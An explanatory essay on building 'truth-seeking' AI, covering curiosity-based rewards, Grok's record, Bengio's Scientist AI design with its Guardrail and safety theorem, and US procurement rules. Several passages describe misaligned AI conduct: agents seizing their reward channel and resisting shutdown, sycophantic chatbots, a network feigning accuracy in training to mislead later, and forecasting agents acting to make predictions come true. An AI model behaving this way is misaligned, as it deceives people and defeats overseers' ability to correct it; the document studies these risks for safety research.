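Most people agree with the second step, that humans are more interesting than rocks, but engineers would need a definition of "interesting" that a machine could apply. Information seems a natural place to start. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If someone picks letters at random from the alphabet, each letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is much easier to predict, since *q* is nearly always followed by *u*, and a reader can guess what follows "the cat sat on the m". Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from their guesses that English carries roughly one bit per letter.

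A page of two thousand random letters therefore contains about 9,400 bits, and a page of *Hamlet* about 2,000. An agent rewarded for collecting new information would read the random letters instead of *Hamlet*. Alexander makes the same point about people, who may be more complex than moon rocks but are less complex than random noise. He suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, there is something extremely boring that satisfies the definition better than we do.

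Researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained agents to play video games by rewarding them for reaching situations they had failed to predict. This worked surprisingly well, because a player has to survive to see anything beyond the familiar start of the game. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch to a random channel, the agent learned the way to the goal much more slowly. It could never predict the next picture, so it could keep collecting rewards by changing the channel. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

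In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, rewarding an agent for getting *better* at predicting. An agent might begin by treating all 26 letters as equally likely, so that each letter carries 4.7 bits of surprise, and then learn whatever there is to learn about a text.

| Text | Surprise per letter at first | Surprise after learning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 4.7 bits | 4.7 bits | 0 |
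| English | 4.7 bits | about 1 bit | about 3.7 bits |
| The letter *a*, repeated | 4.7 bits | 0 | 4.7 bits |

Random letters now have no value, as they should. But the repeated letter offers more improvement than English does. After soon exhausting it, the agent could move on to a page of *b*s, then to *ab* repeated, and so on through endless easy patterns. This is the grains-of-sand problem again. We could give more weight to patterns that explain a great deal, but then we would be telling the machine which truths matter.

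Rewarding progress also makes Alexander's worry about boredom more serious. An agent that has learned everything it can about a subject gets no more reward from it, so if it ever understood humans well, we would be worth as little to it as a page of *a*s. Musk assumes we would stay interesting, and perhaps we would if we kept changing. But Patel pointed out that the machine could make a million kinds of robot, and it might find them more surprising than another century of humans.

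A machine could also become more accurate by making the world simpler. Emily could do this in Greaves's garden only because the children could read her mind, but a powerful machine would not need such a coincidence. Alexander imagines a machine whose goal is to determine the position of every atom in the solar system, and which destroys the solar system because it can be completely certain about empty space.

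### Putting the aim into the machine

Even if engineers had a perfect definition of curiosity, they would still have to get a machine to adopt it. They train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. Alexander explains that many different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose Musk's engineers reward a machine whenever it acts curiously, and it passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It may still care only about things that already exist. It might then one day forbid people to have children, because it has no interest in children who don't exist yet and they would only complicate its picture of the world.

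Yudkowsky and Soares first object that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires, and that training it to seek truth will not make it care about truth in a way that lasts once it is far more intelligent. If they are right, every company that trains AI has this problem, whatever aim it chooses. Alexander thinks Musk's choice makes matters slightly worse, because some of the aims that look most like curiosity are horrible, such as wanting to vivisect people.

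Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is less worried. He accepts that training can instil the wrong aim. One agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests, but it was a very simple system. He argues that AI systems are less likely to learn the wrong aim as they meet a wider range of situations in training, and that language models already understand a good deal of morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, because it was supposed to save lives.

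A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do, but Thorstad is right that failures in simple games don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Thorstad's example also counts against Musk's proposal, because it suggests that a machine shouldn't be given a single aim. GPT-4o refused because it treated the cure as one good among several, whereas a machine whose only aim was to understand cancer would have had no reason to refuse.

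On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk admitted that Grok might not adopt its mission, but said that trying is better than not trying. He also thinks that testing against reality will keep the AI truthful, because nobody can fool physics and a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that Soviet and Nazi scientists were very good at physics. Musk replied that people stuck in a bad system may not believe in it. He gave the example of Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row in Nazi Germany for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. In fact, the Gestapo held von Braun for about two weeks in 1944, and he then went back to working on the V-2 missile, which concentration camp prisoners were building. Building rockets strictly tested his beliefs about physics, but it didn't test whether his purposes were good, since a rocket flies just as well towards London as towards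 the moon.

The same is true of a machine that designs engines. Patel suggested that it might lie to people about what it had built, while getting all the physics right. Musk answered that engineers need to look inside the machine's "mind" and trace a deception to its source, as programmers trace a bug. This is sensible, and he credited Anthropic with good work on it. But a method that could find and correct any bad aim would be useful whatever the machine's aim was, and would do more to make AI safe than choosing truth over other aims.

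Alexander would prefer a machine that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it began cutting people up, he could tell it to stop. If he built it to be curious from the start, he couldn't undo that. But an obedient machine would give its owner a great deal of power, which Musk says he wants to avoid. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes another alternative, a machine that makes accurate predictions but has no aims of its own.

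### Would it discover how to be good?

A supporter of Musk's proposal could defend it without claiming that humans are interesting. If there are truths about right and wrong, a machine that seeks all truths should find those too. It would then learn that it is wrong to keep people in tanks, and would leave us alone.

This argument works only if moral facts exist. If Ayer was right that there are none, the AI has none to find. Many philosophers disagree with him, so we can grant for the sake of argument that moral facts exist.

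It also needs the machine to be able to discover those facts. Scientific instruments don't detect wrongness, and well-informed people who agree about everything else still disagree about abortion and eating meat. Philosophers who believe in moral facts usually say that we learn them by reflecting on our intuitions about cases, as Ross did with his two universes. A machine could read about all our intuitions, but it would have to decide whether to trust them, and if it aimed strictly at truth, it might conclude that they are evidence only of how our ancestors survived.

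Finally, the machine has to care about the moral truths it learns. In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. A chess program that gets better at chess still plays to win, even against a child. Similarly, a machine might know that torture is wrong, just as it knows the mass of the electron, and use either fact only when it helps it learn more.

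Some philosophers reply that this isn't possible, because anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On their view, someone who says "torture is wrong" but is completely indifferent to it hasn't really made a moral judgement. But if understanding moral truths requires caring about them, a machine that cares only about truth won't fully understand them, however long it studies, unless its builders first make it care about morality.

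Bostrom's thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that they are all equally likely, so Thorstad can still argue that a system trained on human writing will probably pick up some human concerns. But Musk's proposal also depends on something like Bostrom's thesis. If every sufficiently intelligent mind became good on its own, the aim it was given wouldn't matter, and there would be no hurry to build a truth-seeking one first.

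The moral truth might also be bad for humans. Suppose the right thing to do is to create as much happiness as possible. A machine that discovered this and acted on it might replace humans with beings who are easier to make happy.

### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Grok has often been wrong in ways that suited its owner or his politics. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the company started to publish them.

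In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares recount that he had tried adjusting the instructions without success and came to think the problem was in the underlying model. He planned to train new versions on cleaner data. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics.

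The incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because xAI had asked in plain English for well-substantiated claims and did not get them. It is weaker evidence for their larger fear about superintelligence, since a chatbot that picks up a repulsive character from its instructions may have no lasting aim.

Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, describes two later episodes. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was a better role model for modern humanity than Jesus Christ, and that he would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said people had tricked it. After the shootings at Bondi Beach in Sydney, a Muslim man named Ahmed al-Ahmed took a rifle from one of the gunmen, but for several hours Grok told people that the hero was an IT professional called Edward Crabtree. Kirschenbaum thinks Grok is an instrument for controlling what X's users take to be real.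 The mistake about Crabtree doesn't show that anyone intended such control, but it does show how widely an error can spread, because users constantly ask Grok whether posts about breaking news are true.

Grok has had mixed results in independent tests of accuracy. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 got 94 per cent of its answers wrong, the worst result of the eight. In August NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news. Grok repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time, close to the average of 35 per cent. The best chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, repeated them 10 per cent of the time.

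In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, asked them thousands of hard factual questions and allowed them to decline to answer. Grok 4 answered about 40 per cent correctly, one of the highest scores, but it answered nearly as many wrongly instead of declining. That result might satisfy someone who wanted only to collect truths and didn't mind errors, but it should not satisfy someone who can't check its answers. xAI has since replaced the versions used in all three tests.

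Musk judges Grok by how bluntly it answers. When he launched a test version of Grok 4.2 in February 2026, he posted screenshots in which it answered contested questions in one word while its rivals hedged. Newsmax reported that it answered "No" when asked whether the United States was built on stolen land and "No" when asked whether schools should teach critical race theory. The second question is about what people should do, so a blunt answer is no more accurate than a cautious one. The answer to the first depends partly on what "stolen" means. Even when a question is purely factual, we would have to check Grok's answers before calling it truth-seeking.

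The most serious complaints about Grok have little to do with accuracy. From late 2025 people used it to make sexual images of real women and children, more than a million sexualised images in all, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr, which relays reports by TechCrunch and The Verge. Former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety, and one said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regards safety as a kind of censorship. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) lists investigations by the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission. In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk and his companies over images of children in the state (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). SpaceX also sells "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which its prospectus lists among its risks, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed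 Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

Grok's record doesn't refute the claim that a machine devoted to understanding the universe would spare us, because there is no good reason to think Grok is such a machine. Its makers trained it to answer questions and keep customers, and told it to be truthful. A better record would not have confirmed the claim either. A chatbot can get every answer right simply because its makers rewarded right answers. Grok also isn't powerful enough for anyone to find out what it would do with humanity if it could choose.

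The record does count against trusting the owner of such an AI to decide when it has found the truth. Musk says that AI must pass what he calls the Galileo test, which requires it to tell the truth even when the truth is unpopular. That is a good test, but Musk's own opinions are probably the hardest for Grok to contradict on X, so someone else should judge whether it passes. The US government faces the same difficulty now that it requires the AI it buys to be truth-seeking.

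## Scientist AI: a predictor trained for accuracy and given no goals

Unlike the truth-seeking machine Musk wants to build, the one Yoshua Bengio wants to build would estimate what is true without pursuing any goal. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio began the project in the spring of 2024, after deciding that warning the public about AI wasn't enough. It grew into LawZero, a research organisation with Bengio as its scientific director.

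Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called the machine Scientist AI. They hoped it would help researchers form and test hypotheses, check what other AI systems were about to do, and help people build more intelligent systems safely. They worried mainly about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They compared an agent trained with rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. A grown bear that understands its own strength can take the fish without doing the tricks. A machine that has learned to collect rewards might likewise work out that it could take over the computer that records them, and then it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

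Ordinary chatbots show a milder form of the problem. Developers first train a language model to predict what people write, then adjust it by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Training on ratings rewards an answer for its effect on the rater, whether or not the answer is true, so a chatbot can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, although nobody intended it. LawZero traces flattery, deception and resistance to being shut down to the same pressure in training.

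### From what people claim to what is so

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to remove this pressure. The design's central part is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability.

Other software rewrites the Predictor's training material before training begins. It records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and almost everything else as claims that somebody made, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The software would record that the society claimed this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

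This also works for sentences that are neither true nor false. Nobody can give a probability to "Hello!", but they can give one to the claim that Bengio said it. Moral claims are handled the same way. Someone who agrees with Ayer that there are no moral facts can still accept that a particular person said torture is wrong, so the designers don't have to decide whether Ayer was right. But this also means they can't promise that the Predictor would find the moral truth if there is one.

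The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claims are true. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent. Before the report, the chance of this was 2 per cent. The newspaper would print such a story 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the bank is insolvent is now

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

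Statisticians call the 2 per cent the prior and the 27 per cent the posterior. A system trained only to imitate newspapers might write that the bank is insolvent, though it probably isn't.

Bengio and his colleagues want the Predictor to give the posterior for every question, based on all the records and a prior that favours simple explanations. No computer could calculate this exactly, so training can only bring the Predictor closer to it. Another network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor gives each a probability. If somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that it is true. For the newspaper story, it might propose that the bank is insolvent and that a rival has spread a rumour. People could read these statements to see how the system reached its answer.

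The design therefore aims at some understanding as well as accurate probabilities. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues expected the machine to use approximate theories, such as chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules, when exact ones would take too much computing power. Chemists still use the ideal gas law for a similar reason.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the evidence, the prior and the limits of the network, and not on the answers' effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If it had started with a 20 per cent chance that the bank was insolvent, the same newspaper story would have raised this to 82 per cent.

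### Being accurate and trying to be accurate

Engineers would train the Predictor by comparing its answers with a fixed set of records and adjusting it to fit them better. They would never adjust it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people acted on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call a system trained this way "disinterested".

Engineers can select the Predictor for accuracy without giving it any goal, even the goal of being accurate. A weather station might test a hundred thermometers and keep the one with the best readings, and that thermometer would still have no goal. But if a robot had the goal of making its temperature reading match the room, and its display was stuck at 20 degrees in a colder room, it could succeed by turning on the heating.

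Announcing a forecast can change the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in his 1948 article "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank will fail, rush to take out their money, and so make it fail. Suppose that when a trusted AI system announces a probability *q* of a bank run, the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Then the only correct announcement is 0.5, because it makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

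We can score each announcement with the Brier penalty, where lower is better. The expected penalty is

(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast has the worst expected score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, whereas announcing 0 or 1 makes the outcome fairly certain. As with Emily in Greaves's garden, the Brier score stops rewarding honest answers once those answers can affect the facts.

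A system that pursued accuracy through its effects would therefore announce 0 or 1. Both would have the same penalty, even though one would save the bank and the other would ruin it, so a small change could determine which the system announced. If the public were slightly more nervous, so that the true chance was 0.1 + 0.85*q*, the penalty would be 0.05 for announcing 1 and still 0.10 for announcing 0. The system would then announce 1 and start the run.

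Computer scientists call this kind of forecasting performative prediction. In a 2020 paper with that title, Juan Perdomo and colleagues distinguished forecasts that are right given their own effects, like 0.5 in this example, from forecasts that score best given their own effects, like 0 and 1. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that when forecasters can influence events, the reports that maximise their expected scores usually differ from what they believe.

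The rule against rewarding consequences must still apply after training ends. Suppose a company released forecasters in ten towns and, a year later, kept the one with the best score. That would probably be one that announced outcomes as certain. Even if none of the ten had a goal, repeating this selection for long enough would produce forecasters that push events towards certainty. Selecting for accuracy is safe in this respect only if the forecasters can't affect the facts used to test them.

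Bengio and colleagues also propose a mathematical test of disinterest. If two futures that the prior treats as exactly alike are swapped, such as heads and tails for an untossed coin, training should treat a system and its mirror image in the same way. A rule that rewarded a system for bringing about heads would fail this test. But the bank example suggests that the test isn't enough. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 both have a penalty of 0.10, so a rule that rewarded accuracy after release would treat a run and no run alike, but would still reward certainty. The plain ban on rewarding consequences excludes such a rule. The 2026 design includes both requirements, but the exact relation between them is left to future work.

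### Choosing what to announce

When somebody uses the system, ordinary computer code called the Scaffold decides what to announce. For the bank, it would use the Predictor to estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement, and look for an announced chance that matches the resulting estimate, which is 0.5. The Predictor can work out these effects without preferring any of them, just as a historian can explain why a general attacked without wanting him to win.

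Sometimes there are several such numbers. Suppose depositors stay calm if the announced chance is below one half, which makes the true chance 0.05, and panic otherwise, which makes it 0.9. Either number would be accurate if announced, so the Scaffold can't choose between them on accuracy. It instead follows a rule that people have written down and checked, such as choosing the forecast that makes harm less likely.

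In other cases no announcement would be right. If drivers stay at home whenever the announced chance of a traffic jam is at least one half, the true chance might be 0.1 after a forecast that high and 0.8 after a lower one. The Scaffold would then announce just under one half, which gives the smallest error, about 0.3.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had suggested asking instead what would happen in an imaginary world where the AI did not exist or had no influence. They were thinking of election forecasts that change how people vote. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 in the imaginary world, but announcing that figure would raise the real chance to 0.18. The system would still announce 0.1, which would be right only about the imaginary world.

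An answer must also pass a check called the Guardrail before the system releases it. The Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the answer. If the answer would raise the odds of harm by too much, the system withholds it. Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a chance of 0.1, or odds of one to nine, if the system gives no answer. Announcing a chance of 0.5 would raise the actual chance to 0.5, making the odds nine times as high, so a strict Guardrail would withhold the only correct forecast. It should also withhold a recipe for mirror bacteria, even from a biologist who is just curious.

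The people who set the threshold are therefore weighing what the public learns against the public's safety. If the design works, the system may leave people ignorant, but it won't deceive them for their own protection. This is like a nurse saying nothing to her dying patient about his daughter rather than lying to him.

But silence isn't always safe. If a doctor asks whether her patient has swallowed a certain poison and the system doesn't answer, the patient may die. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. Somebody also has to specify what counts as harm, and this again raises Musk's question about whose morality to use. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a machine looking for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI the right aims. They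 think the Guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, because the Predictor can consider several interpretations of it and nothing in the system is trying to get round it.

### The safety theorem

Training involves a lot of chance, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated mistakes, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the Guardrail, would raise the odds of such a harm by more than a limit the designers set.

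They then prove that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the highest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy, where a level consists of untrained networks whose answers are about equally far from the posterior. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share at any level. For example, if the highest share is one in a trillion and training could multiply a share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be one, so the theorem would not limit the probability at all.

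The proof is a few lines long, and most of the difficulty is in showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect the multiplier to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward.

To show how small the share might be, they imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. It would have to approve a hundred harmful replies to each of a hundred users before it did the damage in question. Suppose 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

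But mistakes often have a common cause. A Guardrail that failed to recognise how flattery can cut a lonely person off from her friends might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1 per cent of Predictors had this blind spot, at least 1 per cent would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue separately that harmful patterns of error are rare, but they have no measured figure to use instead. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

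Sampling untrained networks will not help much. Almost all of them give useless answers, but the theorem also depends on the few that happen to be nearly as accurate as a well-trained Predictor. Researchers will probably never find one of those by chance, so it is hard to see how sampling could show what share of them is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors at each level of accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

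A simpler argument does not need the multiplier. If more computing power brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior, and a system that used the exact posterior would be safe, then the real system eventually becomes safe too. However, this does not show that a Predictor not yet close to the posterior is safe. It also assumes that the posterior assigns the danger a high enough probability, which it might not do for a new chemical that nobody has tested.

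The theorem doesn't cover several other dangers: people misusing an honest Predictor, harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, training data that somebody has chosen to produce a harmful result, and interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues report no working Predictor or test of one. They state what the software that rewrites the sources has to achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it.

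### Could it have goals anyway?

Natural selection favors animals only for leaving offspring, but it has produced animals that want food and company. Training for accuracy might likewise produce a network with its own goals. Such a network could answer accurately during training to avoid being changed, and mislead people later.

The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks. An animal that wants food is more likely to find it and leave offspring, so natural selection favours wants for their effects on the world. The Predictor's training excludes rewards for such effects. Bengio and colleagues add that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long deception harder. To pursue a hidden aim, it would also have to make many coordinated mistakes, which training penalises. These are good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained with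 rewards for results, but they don't rule such goals out. The Predictor must still model people with goals in great detail to explain what they write, and only experiments can show whether it could do so without picking up similar goals.

The network might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. If a bank forged its accounts so well that any auditor would approve them, the network might represent the forgery internally but still describe the bank as an auditor would. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the task of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the problem by separating "the auditor said the accounts are sound" from "the accounts are sound" and asking for the probability of the second statement. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because the network might represent the forgery in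 a form that can't be expressed in words.

Critics have long doubted that AI systems without goals could compete with agents. In a 2016 essay, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would win because they can act without waiting for people and can choose what to learn next. Bengio and colleagues reply that engineers can put any agency the system needs into the Scaffold, where people can inspect it, and leave the Predictor without any. A research system could then search databases and run simulations while the Predictor only judged the results. But the theorem covers only the Predictor and its Guardrail. It doesn't show that agents built around them are safe, which is a serious gap if most customers want agents.

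### Agents that seek the truth

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They expect AI systems to act increasingly as scientists, journalists and archivists. They call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals such as knowledge without constant human direction and affects what people come to know.

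They observe that present systems don't really seek truth. For example, a chatbot may look up a citation only because training rewarded it for citations that exist, which makes its pursuit of accuracy "largely instrumental". They would like to give future agents a drive to look for information, question their own conclusions and search for contrary evidence.

When the records don't settle a question, the Predictor can only report uncertainty, while an agent could look for the missing evidence. But an agent that can act to improve its forecasts may also act to make them come true. Marchal and colleagues describe this danger, using the example of an agent that trades to validate a false prediction about a market. They suggest penalising agents that reach their goals by misleading a person or another agent. This may not catch the trading agent, because its prediction will have come true by the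 time anybody checks.

A better safeguard would be to reward an agent for finding evidence but not for making its forecasts come true. For example, an agent asked to forecast a harvest could order satellite photographs but not fertiliser, which would change the harvest. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar limit for the code around the Predictor, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear. That code may use a tool only to improve the answer to the current question, and whatever it finds counts only as further evidence.

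Bengio and colleagues measure how close the Predictor comes to the posterior, while Marchal and colleagues also care about how AI affects people's own beliefs and thinking. They worry that people who get every answer from a machine will become worse at thinking. If a student shows an agent her notes, they would rather it ask what she thinks of the structure than offer to write the essay. They also note that a user may prefer quick answers that confirm what she already believes, so an agent that gives her what she wants could leave her beliefs less accurate.

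Neither group argues that accuracy is good in itself. Marchal and colleagues want people to be able to rely on AI and make good decisions together. Bengio and colleagues want a machine that is safe and helps scientists. Nothing in their case for Scientist AI would count against a less accurate machine that was just as safe and helped scientists cure as many diseases. They treat accuracy as a means, and they don't want the Predictor to value it at all. The Predictor would be like Zagzebski's coffee machine, which makes good coffee without caring about coffee. LawZero takes as a principle that a machine can understand the world without having preferences about what happens in it.

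Someone who thinks accuracy is good for its own sake could still support the project, because people would learn from the Predictor. But if she wants to maximise accuracy, and the only beliefs at stake in the bank run are those of people who trust the announcement, she has the same reason as a truth-seeking machine to announce a probability of 1 to the nervous public and start the run. If she thinks that respecting accuracy means telling people what is likely to be true, she will announce the correct probability or say nothing.

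## The US rule that AI bought by the government be truth-seeking

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the AI that the US government buys to be truthful. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Grok, only if its developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

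The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second principle is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Its developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A developer can therefore meet this last requirement by disclosing the judgement, for instance by publishing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any question. Disclosure doesn't excuse falsehoods, since a model that gets the date of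 a treaty wrong isn't truthful even if its developer warned users that it might.

### From the order to the contract

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending. Its director issued them that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which required agencies to ask every vendor for a policy on acceptable uses; a summary of the model's training, risks and test results; guides for users; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of answers that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid asking for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that developers usually keep secret.

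Vought repeated the definition of neutrality but left out the words "such as DEI". He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too, and he didn't require the principles for free open-source models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting officers mandatory instructions in May. Vought's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

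The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, wrote three versions of a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out that the June draft was stricter because contractors had to "ensure" that a model complied. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause replaces the detailed principles with a single duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

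GSA still kept considerable powers. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may test a model for truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend it at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model materially less truthful. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it.

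The Pentagon chose to keep both principles. Its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out templates on 20 October 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). They include a form for choosing which disclosures to require, and wording for the invitation to vendors and the contract. Officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

The guidance also contains a procedure for disputed answers. If an analyst reports that a model gave a false answer about who signed a treaty, her department can send the company a written notice. The company then has 15 business days to respond, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, presumably by correcting the model or defending the answer. If the department requires a correction and the company doesn't make it, the company has broken a material term of its contract, and the department can act on the breach.

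Under the executive order, an agency that ends a contract for non-compliance, after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem, charges the vendor for taking the system out of use. GSA capped that charge at 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000, besides losing the rest of the work.

As of late October 2026, no vendor appears to have lost a contract under the rule or gone to court over one. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court, but over the department's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. The Vanguard USA (2026) found nothing in Harper's report or Vought's memorandum linking that case to the new templates, and it expects the first practical test when the Pentagon invites bids under the new wording. A company that loses a federal contract for default can normally appeal to a board of contract appeals or to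 the Court of Federal Claims, so judges may eventually have to decide whether a chatbot was truthful.

### The government's case and the objections to it

The government argues that it shouldn't pay for answers that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The order concedes that officials should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, but the government can be more selective about the AI it buys. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the order protects Americans from answers that DEI has biased "at the cost of accuracy".

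The order gives three examples, and only one is clearly about accuracy. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures, which is an error if the user wanted to see what they looked like. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is unequal treatment but not a false statement. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would call this terrible moral judgement, but no measurement could show that it was inaccurate, and Ayer would have said that it was neither true nor false.

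Companies objected strongly to the June draft's requirement that they "ensure" compliance. A language model generates words by probability, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still give about a thousand false answers in a million. Will (2026) quotes several of the complaints in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which offers its customers other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything that a third party's "probabilistic AI system" does. A coalition of contractors said that its members generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. BSA, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services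 Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026).

The companies were right about "ensure", and the final clause largely gives them what they wanted. But a vendor who can't promise that every answer will be true can still promise an error rate, and a buyer can check it. If a model gets 1 per cent of a certain kind of question wrong, a random sample of 10,000 of them will usually contain between 80 and 120 mistakes. If the vendor had promised that rate, 300 mistakes would be good evidence that the true rate was higher.

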